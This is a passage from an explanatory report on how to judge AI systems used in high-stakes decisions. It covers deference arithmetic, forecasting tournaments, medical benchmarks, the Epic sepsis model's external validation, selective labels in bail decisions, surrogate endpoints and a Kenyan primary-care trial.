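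Their account also helps explain Meehl's results. Where the regularities are weak, as in predicting parole or college grades, people overlook some useful signs and use others inconsistently, while a formula weights each sign the same way every time. Kahneman later contrasted anaesthetists, who see the effects of their decisions within minutes, with radiologists, who seldom hear about the tumours they missed.

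Feedback is even scarcer for the high-stakes decisions this report covers. An oncologist may get no feedback for years on advice about hormone drugs. A doctor who performs 500 colonoscopies a year can expect to perforate a bowel about once every 28 months, which is too rare to learn much from experience about which patients are at risk. When the right answer is contested, the feedback doctors get is mostly their colleagues' agreement or disapproval, so they learn to conform.

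AI systems have the same problem in a different form. Developers can train a model on the records of thousands of patients followed for 15 years, far more than any doctor could remember, but the model then learns how patients fared under the treatments of 15 years ago. It also has few examples of rare harms to learn from, and if its developers use experts' opinions as the right answers, it learns to reproduce those opinions. So when a doctor has poor grounds for confidence about an outcome that takes years to appear, that is not a reason to rely on an AI system unless someone has shown that the system does better.

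### What clinicians know

Mark Tonelli, an intensive care physician, has defended clinical judgment as a source of knowledge in its own right. In *The philosophical limits of evidence-based medicine* (1998), he argued that more research on groups cannot close the gap between such research and the care of an individual patient. In *Integrating evidence into clinical practice* (2006), he named five kinds of consideration that can bear on a decision: research results, clinical experience, knowledge of how the disease works, the patient's goals and values, and features of the healthcare system. He argued that none of them always outranks the others and that the clinician has to weigh them afresh in each case.

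Grove and Meehl answer part of this well. They point out that a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette will prefer a revolver with one bullet to one with five, even though he is a unique individual and will play only once. Group statistics are often the best guide to what will happen to one person, but they don't show what that person wants, which is part of what Tonelli calls knowledge.

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, make a similar case with an imaginary patient. A 75-year-old with a history of gut bleeding arrives at hospital with a small blood clot in the lung. An AI system recommends a full dose of anticoagulant drugs, which prevent further clots but can cause dangerous bleeding. The doctor would rather watch and wait, because the patient seems stable and is worried about bleeding after a bad experience with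 such drugs. Pozzi and colleagues think the doctor's trained "gut feeling" and the patient's own account are valuable evidence, which the system may be unable to use. They suggest that the disagreement could improve the decision by leading the doctor to reconsider and choose a short course of the drugs as a compromise.

A compromise is possible only when the options lie on a scale. Grove and Meehl point out that a dental school cannot both admit and reject the same applicant. A compromise may also be worse than either plan. The patient's fear of bleeding deserves weight, because the patient will live with the result. The doctor's impression that the patient is stable is a prediction, and Pozzi and colleagues offer no evidence that such impressions improve on a validated system. If the impressions do improve on it, they may be best used as another input, like the psychiatrists' ratings in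 the electroshock study.

### Replacing one's judgment or adding to it

Philosophers disagree about what people should do with their own reasons once they have found a better judge. Linda Zagzebski defends preemption for human authorities, which means that the better judge's verdict replaces those reasons. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines the same idea for AI systems. The main support for preemption is the track-record argument. A doctor who always follows a system that is right more often than she is will be right as often as the system. If she weighs its verdict against her own reasons, she will sometimes depart from it, and she risks losing accuracy each time.

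Lange rejects preemption. Even an excellent system can miss something that the user knows, and its good record may lead users to assume that it has considered everything. Users may also find it hard to notice when they are trusting a bad system, because it shows none of the hesitation or incoherence that reveals a poor human expert. Finally, a doctor who discards her own reasons and receives only a verdict no longer understands why she believes the diagnosis.

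Lange prefers a total evidence view, on which the system's output is one reason among others, though often a weighty one. In practice, he thinks users should defer by default to a system that has proven superior. He would have them withhold or reconsider that deference if the question lies outside the domain in which researchers validated the system, if there are signs of systematic bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees, or if they have independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. He thinks few current systems deserve such deference, but that some narrow ones for medical imaging come close.

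The last condition covers Meehl's broken leg, and a doctor can often check the first by reading the system's documentation. The condition about errors is much harder to apply when outcomes are slow or rare, because a system could be wrong for years before anyone noticed a pattern. Lange also does not say how close in reliability another authority must be to count. His rule is a kind of preemption with exceptions, because a user who meets none of the four conditions follows the system. That may be sensible, but it departs less from Zagzebski than his talk of weighing all the evidence suggests.

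### The arithmetic of disagreement

A numerical example shows what each view gets right. Suppose an AI system is right in 90 of every 100 yes-or-no cases and a clinician in 80. Suppose their errors are independent, so the clinician is equally likely to be wrong whether the system is right or wrong. Both are then right in 72 cases and both wrong in 2. Only the system is right in 18, and only the clinician in 8. They disagree in 26 cases, and the system is right in 18 of those, or about 69%.

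The result for patients depends on how the clinician handles the 26 disagreements:

| What the clinician does when they disagree | Correct decisions per 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Always keeps to her own judgment | 80 |
| Overrides the system half the time, at random | 85 |
| Always follows the system | 90 |
| Overrides it in 4 of the 8 cases where it is wrong and 3 of the 18 where it is right | 91 |
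| Overrides it in exactly the 8 cases where it is wrong | 98 |

Overriding the system helps on balance only if the clinician can identify enough of the 31% of disagreements in which she is right. She must be more than 2.25 times as likely to override the system when it is wrong as when it is right, because it is right in 18 disagreements for every 8 in which she is right. The track-record argument holds only if she cannot do this. Sometimes she cannot, but high average accuracy for the system does not prove it.

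Errors are seldom independent in practice. A blurred image is hard for everyone, and a system trained on doctors' readings may make the same mistakes they do. If the doctor and the system were both wrong in 6 cases instead of 2, the system would be right in 14 of 18 disagreements, or 78%. With these accuracies, it would be right in at least two-thirds of disagreements whatever the pattern of errors. Shared errors strengthen the case for following the system when the two disagree, but they also make agreement weaker evidence that both are right.

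The example supports the total evidence view in one respect. When the clinician and the system agree, they are right 97% of the time, but when they disagree, the system is right 69% of the time. A clinician who discarded her own opinion would be 90% confident in both situations. She would still give the same yes-or-no answer, but she would miss the chance to order another test when one is most needed.

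The clinician might also act against the more likely answer. Suppose that half of the patients have a disease, that the clinician and the system are each as accurate with sick patients as with healthy ones, and that missing the disease is five times as bad as treating a healthy person. If the system finds no disease but the clinician thinks the patient has it, the chance of disease is 31%. Treatment is worthwhile when that chance is above one in six, so the clinician should treat the patient even though the system is probably right.

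Pozzi and colleagues discuss Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel's proposal to get a second physician's opinion whenever an AI diagnosis contradicts the first physician's. If the second physician is also right 80% of the time and makes independent errors, letting her settle the 26 disagreements produces 92.8 correct decisions per 100 cases, which is better than always following the system. If she makes exactly the same mistakes as the first physician, only 80 decisions are correct. Pozzi and colleagues object that a second opinion takes time, which a patient with a clot in the lung may not have, and that the second physician may propose yet another treatment.

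This assumes that the 90% and 80% figures are known. For the man considering hormone drugs, nobody knows how often his oncologist or the AI report recommends the better course.

### Explanation or proven reliability

A clinician deciding whether to override a system often wants to know why it gave its answer. Many of the most accurate systems are opaque, meaning they are too complex for anyone to follow how they turn inputs into outputs. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, distinguishes two positions on using them. On the Explanation View, a clinician needs an explanation that lets her understand why the system produced a given output. On the Validation View, she is justified in using the output if the system has met the safety and reliability standards that medicine sets for drugs and devices.

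Supporters of the Validation View point out that doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism remains unknown after decades of research, because randomized trials have shown that they work. They also distrust the available explanations of AI outputs. A heat map, for example, colours the parts of a lung image that most influenced the output, but does not show which features of those parts mattered. Clinicians tend to assume that these were the features they would have looked for themselves. Critics of such explanations add that software that explains an answer afterwards may give a plausible rationale that has little to do with how the system reached it.

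Holm replies that a written description can supplement a heat map, and that a simplified account can still explain something, just as the ideal gas law helps people understand real gases even though it misdescribes them. His main argument concerns patients. In an example he borrows from Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate, but not why this operation is more likely to have good results than the alternatives. Holm thinks this is too little information for a decision that doctor and patient are supposed to make together, though he accepts that validated accuracy may be enough for some other decisions.

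The example makes a persuasive case that the woman lacks information she needs, but an explanation of the model might not provide it. She needs to know how much the larger operation would improve her chances compared with a smaller one, and how certain that is. She could learn this from a good trial without learning anything about the model, and even a perfectly faithful account of how the model works would not help her much if nobody had compared the two operations. The comparison with drugs also sets a higher standard than some supporters of the Validation View may realize, since a system that has passed only accuracy tests has not met the standard that those drugs met.

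Explanations could still help clinicians to recognize "broken legs", cases where the model has not accounted for a decisive fact. Anyone could read Burgess's list of 21 facts and see what was missing. But when a system takes in a whole medical record, a doctor may not know whether it has accounted for last week's operation. Telling her which information the system received would often be more useful than showing her a heat map. Pozzi and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations can backfire by giving users a false sense of justification, so trials of clinicians working with AI are needed to show whether a given explanation improves their choices about when to override.

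### Forecasting as a pure track record

Forecasting tournaments come close to judging AI systems by reliability alone. The organizers ask what will happen, then score the probabilities that each competitor gave, whatever the reasoning behind them. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has compared AI systems with a team of its professional forecasters since 2024. In spring 2026, ten professionals and the ten best bots answered 99 of the same questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined the forecasts within each team, usually by taking the median, and scored the teams against each other, with a score of zero meaning they did equally well.

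The bots lost by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 they lost by 1.25, with a confidence interval running from a loss of 4.87 to a win of 2.37. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the gap then shrank to 0.26 points. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. Any remaining difference is probably small, though this result does not prove that the teams are equally good. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every bot. The choice of bots also mattered, since a team of all 274 lost by 12.08 points.

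The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) similarly reports that several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to adjust for the different questions that AI systems have answered since. In *Not So Fast* (2026), Good Judgment objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is fair. The Metaculus contest avoids relying on old human forecasts by having professionals answer new questions each season.

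Good Judgment also notes that an earlier model's forecasts, those of GPT-4.5, correlated almost perfectly (0.994) with the prediction-market prices it had been shown. A system that repeats market prices can earn an excellent score, but it also repeats the market's errors, and someone who already knows the prices learns nothing from it.

An excellent record on ordinary forecasting questions may not carry over to advice. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, distinguishes ordinary questions, such as whether a party will win an election, from conditional ones, such as how likely a market crash is if it wins. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions. Causal questions, such as whether the victory would cause the crash, are harder still, because a bad economy might cause both. A doctor choosing a treatment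 faces a causal question, but nobody can observe how the same patient would fare under each option. The institute is therefore testing AI systems on a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

Alexander also writes that good forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated the speed of AI progress year after year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI has since done so. A single miss like this could be chance, but repeated underestimates suggest that skill at forecasting most subjects does not guarantee skill at forecasting a fast-changing one.

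This difficulty is especially acute for questions about the distant future. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is sound advice for a question that resolves in three months but may be poor advice for one that resolves in thirty years. Suppose one forecaster thinks a certain kind of disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each month, and another thinks 0.3%. Their three-month forecasts will be 0.3% and 0.9%, and a tournament with 99 separate questions of this kind could easily end without a single disaster, whichever forecaster was right. Over thirty years, the same monthly rates imply a 30% chance and a 66% chance. Thousands of short questions might be enough to identify the better monthly figure, but the long forecast also depends on that figure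 staying the same for thirty years, which no tournament that ends within months can test.

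## Accuracy tests on past cases and examinations

Most evidence about AI judgments comes from tests on cases whose answers are already known, because these tests are quick and cheap and put no patient at risk. Researchers give the system the cases and count how often its output matches the reference standard. The cases may be stored scans with biopsy results, examination questions with an answer key, or vignettes, which are short written descriptions of a patient.

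### Sensitivity, specificity and false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, which is what a doctor responding to an alarm wants to know.

Suppose a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity tests 10,000 patients, 2% of whom have some condition. It flags 180 of the 200 sick patients. It also flags 10% of the 9,800 healthy patients, which makes 980 false alarms, so only 180 of the 1,160 alarms, or about 16%, are correct. If it tested 10,000 patients at a clinic where 20% had the condition, it would give 1,800 true alarms and 800 false ones, and 69% would be correct. In a study where half the patients were sick, the figure would be 90%, which few hospitals would see in practice.

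An alarm that is right 16% of the time can still be useful. In this example, 2% of all patients have the disease, but only 0.2% of those without an alarm do. A 16% chance of disease may justify a blood test, though not an operation.

Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, does not reveal the problem. The system in the example is right 90% of the time, but a program that called every patient healthy would be right 98% of the time. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) warns against relying on accuracy alone for this reason.

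Many systems produce a risk score, and the hospital chooses the score at which an alarm sounds. A lower threshold catches more sick patients but also raises more false alarms. To compare systems without fixing a threshold, researchers use the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on how the system ranks patients, so a system can have a high AUC and still overstate every patient's risk by a factor of two. A doctor who treats whenever the risk exceeds one in six also needs the scores to be calibrated, meaning that about 20% of patients with a stated risk of 20% have the disease.

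### Test cases that are easier than patients

Developers usually set aside some of their cases for testing. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* (Basile, Villaschi and colleagues, 2026) describes a common split in cardiology as 70% for training, 20% for tuning and 10% for the final test. This stops a model from scoring well by memorizing its training cases, but all the cases still come from the same place. A model trained at one specialist centre to detect thickened heart muscle may learn quirks of that centre's scanner. Because the test images come from the same scanner, the quirks help the model there too, and the test cannot expose the mistake. Basile and colleagues therefore regard external validation as indispensable, meaning that a system should be tested on people and places that played no part in building it.

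Outsiders often cannot tell which test cases are new to a language model, because companies train models on vast, undisclosed collections of text that may include published case reports and the benchmarks themselves. Test cases can also contain clues to the answer. If a patient's record already shows a prescription for antibiotics, a model needs little skill to predict an infection. McKinney and colleagues advise giving the model only the information available at the relevant point in the patient's care.

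When researchers pick cases of a disease for a test set, they tend to pick clear ones. Suppose a system detects 98% of clear cases and 60% of ambiguous ones. On a test set with nine clear cases for every ambiguous one, its sensitivity is about 94%. On a ward where half the cases are ambiguous, it is 79%. Including every patient who arrived during a set period, rather than choosing cases, largely avoids this bias.

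Vignettes also make the task easier because the writer already knows which facts matter. A vignette about a man with back pain might mention his weight loss and the cancer he had ten years ago, but in a clinic someone has to think to ask about them. A patient who consults a chatbot may never mention the cancer, which is one reason people using an AI system can do worse than the system does alone. Some newer tests make the model question a simulated patient and order investigations, but most examination questions still describe a single point in time and supply the facts.

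### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known external validation in medical AI tested a model that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of patient-record software, released the model in 2018. It recalculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In Epic's own tests at three sites, the model's AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83.

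*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model against the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. The model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only about 12% of its alarms were correct. Doctors were already handling most of the 843 cases it caught, since all but 183 of those patients had received timely antibiotics.

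Most of the gap between the two sets of figures probably came from the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains why in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognize sepsis, which is little help to a doctor who has not yet recognized it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded warnings that came after clinicians had intervened. Singh thought the two sides disagreed about what sepsis is and when it starts, not that Epic had miscalculated. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

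Later studies mostly supported the Michigan finding. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled results from 11 sites and found an AUC of 0.65, with individual sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. Independent tests do not always find much lower accuracy than the developer reported. Epic's index for patients who may soon need intensive care or die scored 0.80 in the company's tests and 0.79 in independent ones. But its end-of-life index fell from 0.89 to 0.76, and a hospital could not have known before buying which index would perform as reported.

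Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version performed better than the old one at all four. However, the alarm threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases differed between health systems. It was a score of 14 out of 100 at one and 37 at another. At these thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the flagged visits involved sepsis.

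At Michigan, 13% of the new version's alarms were right, hardly more than the 12% found in 2021, although it caught 60% of sepsis cases instead of 33% and specificity was 83% in both studies. The two studies defined sepsis differently, but the share of correct alarms barely rose mainly because sepsis was rarer among the later visits, which included emergency patients. If sepsis had been as common as in the first study, about 20% of the alarms would have been right.

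The test also favored the new version more than it appears to. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up between 10% and 30% of the cases at each site. The researchers did not study whether the model reduced deaths. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organizations were still using the first version.

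### Outcomes known only for some people

The 2026 study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both cultures and antibiotics. If the model flagged a case that doctors never noticed, the study recorded a false alarm.

The problem of missing outcomes is worse in court. A judge deciding on bail wants to know whether the defendant will come back for trial, but she can find out only if she releases him. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Past decisions determine which outcomes appear in the data, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample.

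Researchers might fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. But the judge saw things that the records leave out. She may have jailed one of two men with identical records because he came to the hearing drunk. If she was right that he posed a greater risk, the assumption makes defendants like him look safer than they were, and makes any algorithm that would have released them look better than it is.

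Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which uses differences in how lenient judges are. In a hypothetical court that assigns cases to judges at random, the most lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and a stricter one releases 70, of whom 12 fail to return. Researchers use the algorithm to pick the 20 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 and count them as jailed. They know what happened to the other 70 because the lenient judge released them all. If only 8 failed to return, the algorithm did better than the stricter judge while releasing the same number of people. The method can't test the algorithm on the 10 defendants whom even the lenient judge kept in jail, some of whom the algorithm might have released.

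In other cases the data give only a range. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting this problem with small loans. When the AI system was stricter than the loan officer, the repayment records showed who had been right, but when it was more lenient there was no loan and so no record. The range can be wide for bail decisions. Suppose that, out of 1,000 defendants, the judge jailed 100 whom the algorithm would have released. Either the judge or the algorithm was wrong about each of them, but nobody knows which. If the algorithm made 40 fewer errors than the judge on the other 900, its total could be anywhere from 140 fewer errors than the judge's to 60 more. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise offers only partial answers when judges may have acted on unrecorded information.

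A different study design can answer exactly a slightly different question, whether AI advice helps judges. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) suggests deciding at random in which cases the judge sees the AI recommendation. Say that judges without it jail 300 of 1,000 defendants, and 70 of those they release fail to return. With it, they jail 280 of another 1,000, and 60 of those they release fail to return. Nobody knows how many people in either group would have failed to return if all had been released, but because the groups were formed at random, the number should be about the same in both and cancels out when they are compared. So if 10 fewer such people were released in the second group, 10 more must have been jailed. Since the judges jailed 20 fewer people overall, they must have jailed 30 fewer who would have returned. The algorithm's performance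 on its own can still only be given as a range.

### Medical benchmarks and their answer keys

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 language models on 30 medical benchmarks. The best models have largely mastered the older tests of medical knowledge, so those tests no longer show which of them is better. The average score across all the models was 78% on MedQA, which has questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, and 24% on MedXpertQA, a set of specialist questions. These averages show which tests are hard, but they don't measure how good AI is now, because they include some very small models and newer models have since overtaken the strongest ones tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

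A score also depends on more than medical knowledge. Some models changed their answers when the researchers reordered the options. Simple marking software rejected correct answers that were in the wrong format. Warner and colleagues used other language models to mark answers to open-ended questions, and some of these models could correct poor reference answers.

Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that the answer keys have a deeper fault, because developers train and test medical AI on what people have written about treatments when they should use what happened to the patients who received them. Of the models they surveyed, only a few small ones had learned from treatments paired with their real outcomes, and those were trained on coded health records instead of language. Of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models, 789 nominally concerned treatment, and 702 of those took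 guidelines or human opinion as the right answer. Only 16 were reusable treatment benchmarks that involved real outcomes.

Kaul and Khurshid give an example involving drug labels, which some benchmarks use as a source of correct answers. A 28-year-old woman had been hospitalized nine times in a year with pancreatitis. Her doctors found a variant in the gene involved in cystic fibrosis and gave her ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug. The pancreatitis resolved. Kaul and Khurshid turned the case into a multiple-choice question and had Google's Gemini check the answers against the drug's label, imitating one benchmark's automated procedure. Gemini marked "ineffective" as correct. When they also gave it the case report, it chose "effective, with low certainty". The label is no evidence that the drug is ineffective for pancreatitis, because labels do not cover unapproved uses, though one recovery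 is only weak evidence that it works. Pharmacists also review that benchmark's questions and might have caught the error.

Guidelines can mislead in a similar way. OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers doctors' questions from guidelines and other authoritative sources, recommended a higher dose of a diuretic for an 87-year-old woman with swollen feet. In the published case, her physician realized that one of her other drugs was causing the swelling, so he stopped that drug and reduced the diuretic. A benchmark based on agreement with guidelines could give the physician a lower score for that decision.

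Their strongest criticism is of HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, in which a language model marks answers against criteria written by clinicians. OpenAI reported that the marker, GPT-4.1, agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another. In 5,105 cases, two clinicians and GPT-4.1 each judged whether an answer contained factual errors, and all three agreed in 3,380 (66%). If those unanimous verdicts were all correct, GPT-4.1's accuracy could be anywhere from 66% to 100%, depending on how many of the remaining cases it judged correctly. Its accuracy could also be below 66%, because all three could be wrong together.

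Kaul and Khurshid want developers to train models on long-term patient records and test whether the models can predict the results of randomized trials. They accept that most record databases are not ready for this and that the change could take years. They answer the objection that trials have flaws of their own by arguing that researchers can use the known features of a trial's design to separate its bias from the treatment's effect. They also respond to the objection that any usable system must conform to guidelines and professional consensus, arguing that medical evidence is full of controversy, which AI should help to resolve.

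Critics of these tests are right that agreement with experts cannot show that a system is better than the experts, but they underrate good guidelines. A recommendation based on several large trials already summarizes real outcomes, and does so better than raw hospital records, because in those records doctors chose who got which drug. The criticism has more force where a guideline is based on consensus, or where a patient has several illnesses at once. Testing models on trial results is a good idea if the results were published after the model's training ended. Otherwise the model may reproduce results from its training data.

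### What a failed test is worth

Familiar cases, clear cases and ready-made facts all make a system look better than it is. A system that still does badly is unlikely to do well on a ward, and if accuracy is necessary for benefit, a trial isn't needed to show this. The Michigan researchers used only stored records to show that a model in use at hundreds of hospitals missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Some of a system's apparent errors may be errors in the answer key, though, so it is worth having someone read a sample of them before rejecting the system.

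Accuracy tests can also show where a system fails. The second Epic model did better where more of the sepsis began before patients reached the hospital, so a hospital where most sepsis develops on the wards should expect less from it. McKinney and colleagues recommend planning separate analyses by age, sex, race and ethnicity, because an average can hide a failure in one group. These analyses are less precise for small groups. If a system catches 90 of 100 sick patients, the confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 82% to 95%, but if it catches 9 of 10, the interval runs from about 56% to nearly 100%.

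A hospital considering a system can also run it silently, letting it score current patients without showing staff the results. Wong and colleagues kept the first Epic model running this way after the second had taken over the alerts, to compare the two on the same patients. A silent run includes patients as they arrive and uses only the facts on record at the time. This avoids most of the ways that tests on stored cases overstate a system's accuracy, though the hospital still has to decide what counts as sepsis.

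## Surrogate measures when the final outcome is slow

Finding out whether an accurate system helps patients can take years. In the meantime, researchers often rely on a surrogate measure that changes sooner, such as the number of errors in treatment plans. Drug researchers have done this for decades, sometimes with disastrous results.

### The heart drugs that raised deaths

People who survive a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts keep producing many extra beats. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, including encainide and flecainide, and it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began testing this in 1987. According to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the researchers first gave patients the drugs openly to see who responded, and then randomized only the responders.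 Everyone in the randomized comparison had therefore already improved on the surrogate measure, the suppression of extra beats.

In April 1989 the researchers stopped both drugs because patients taking them were dying more often, including from the sudden rhythm failures that the drugs were supposed to prevent. Both drugs would have looked successful in a trial that recorded only heartbeats. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports the final figures: after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

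Other surrogates have failed in the same way. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes a drug for severe sepsis that brought more patients out of shock within 72 hours but raised the death rate.

### Prentice's condition

In the year the heart drugs were stopped, the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate would have to do to replace the final outcome in a trial. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, required that once the surrogate is known, knowing the treatment as well does not help to predict the final outcome. In a simplified form,

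P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

where Y is the final outcome, S is the surrogate and T is the treatment. Among patients whose heartbeats look the same, the risk of death must be the same whether or not they took the drug. The surrogate must also predict the final outcome, or a change in it would mean nothing. If a surrogate meets both requirements, researchers can use it to test whether a treatment affects the final outcome at all, though not necessarily to learn how large the effect is.

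Invented figures show how a surrogate can predict deaths well and still fail the condition:

| | Extra beats continue | Extra beats stop | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 36 of 600 die (6%) | 8 of 400 die (2%) | 44 of 1,000 die |
| Drug | 12 of 100 die (12%) | 63 of 900 die (7%) | 75 of 1,000 die |

In both groups, patients whose extra beats stop are less likely to die. The drug stops the extra beats in 900 patients out of 1,000, so a doctor who knew this and the death rates on placebo would expect only 24 deaths with the drug. Instead, 75 patients die, because the drug does harm in some way that does not show in the heartbeat. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of reversal the surrogate paradox.

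The biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets wrote that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, which quotes them, explains that candidate surrogates usually correlate with the outcome across patients, but a treatment's effect on the surrogate much less often predicts its effect on the outcome. One reason is that a treatment can affect the outcome directly, as the heart drugs did. Another is that the surrogate and the outcome may share a cause. A badly scarred heart, for example, may produce extra beats and also be more likely to fail, and suppressing the beats does not remove the scar. A third is that doctors may change a patient's other treatment when they see the surrogate improve.

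Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when comparing blood pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Even for a single purpose, a suitable surrogate can be hard to define. Prentice considered using advanced breast cancer instead of death from breast cancer to compare screening programmes. The definition of "advanced" has to meet two conflicting requirements. It must be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out kill hardly anyone, and narrow enough that a woman with an advanced cancer faces the same risk of death whether or not she was screened.

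### Cancer drugs approved before survival is known

Regulators accept surrogates that fall well short of Prentice's condition when patients cannot wait. The FDA created its accelerated approval programme in 1992 after patients' advocates pressed for more flexibility, according to *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*. The agency can approve a drug for a serious disease because it changes an unvalidated surrogate that the agency considers reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The manufacturer must then run further trials to confirm the benefit.

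*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* followed 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. Manufacturers had confirmed a benefit for 51 (57%) and withdrawn 16, and the other 23 were still unresolved. Twenty-seven uses (30%) had evidence of longer survival, 30 had none, and the answer was unknown for the remaining 33. So at least 24 of the 51 confirmed uses had no demonstrated survival benefit. Some of those drugs may still be worth taking, since a drug can ease symptoms without lengthening life.

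Approving a drug early can be right even if it probably doesn't work. Suppose a surrogate gives promising results three years before survival results are due. If the drug works, it will save 1,000 lives a year, and if it doesn't, its side effects will kill 200 people a year. With a 30% chance that it works, early approval saves an average of 160 lives a year (0.3 × 1,000 − 0.7 × 200), or 480 over the three years.

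The calculation depends on the survival results arriving on time. Once they arrive, regulators can keep the drug if it works and withdraw it if it does not, which saves an average of 300 lives a year. Each year of delay therefore means 140 fewer lives saved, and a delay of about three and a half years cancels the gain from approving the drug early. Delay can also be a bad sign. In the study of time to full approval, which covered 102 cancer drug uses that eventually won it, confirmatory trials tended to finish soonest for the drugs with the largest benefits.

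A hospital that adopts an AI system because of an early measure is similarly betting that the measure predicts the final outcome. The bet is better if someone later measures that outcome. A large Swedish trial of AI in mammography took this approach, reporting early measures before later ones.

### Two studies of AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have about three years of training and often no senior colleague to ask. The company built a tool called AI Consult, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the clinician's notes during the visit and checks the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment. A green signal means it found no problem, yellow offers advice, and red warns of a serious problem.

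Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied about 40,000 visits after Penda had randomly given half of the clinicians in each clinic access to AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After a month's introduction, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that the panel found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

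Patients' own reports differed much less between the two groups. Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visit and reached about 39% of them. Of those, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and employs several of the researchers, but the researchers reported these weaker results plainly.

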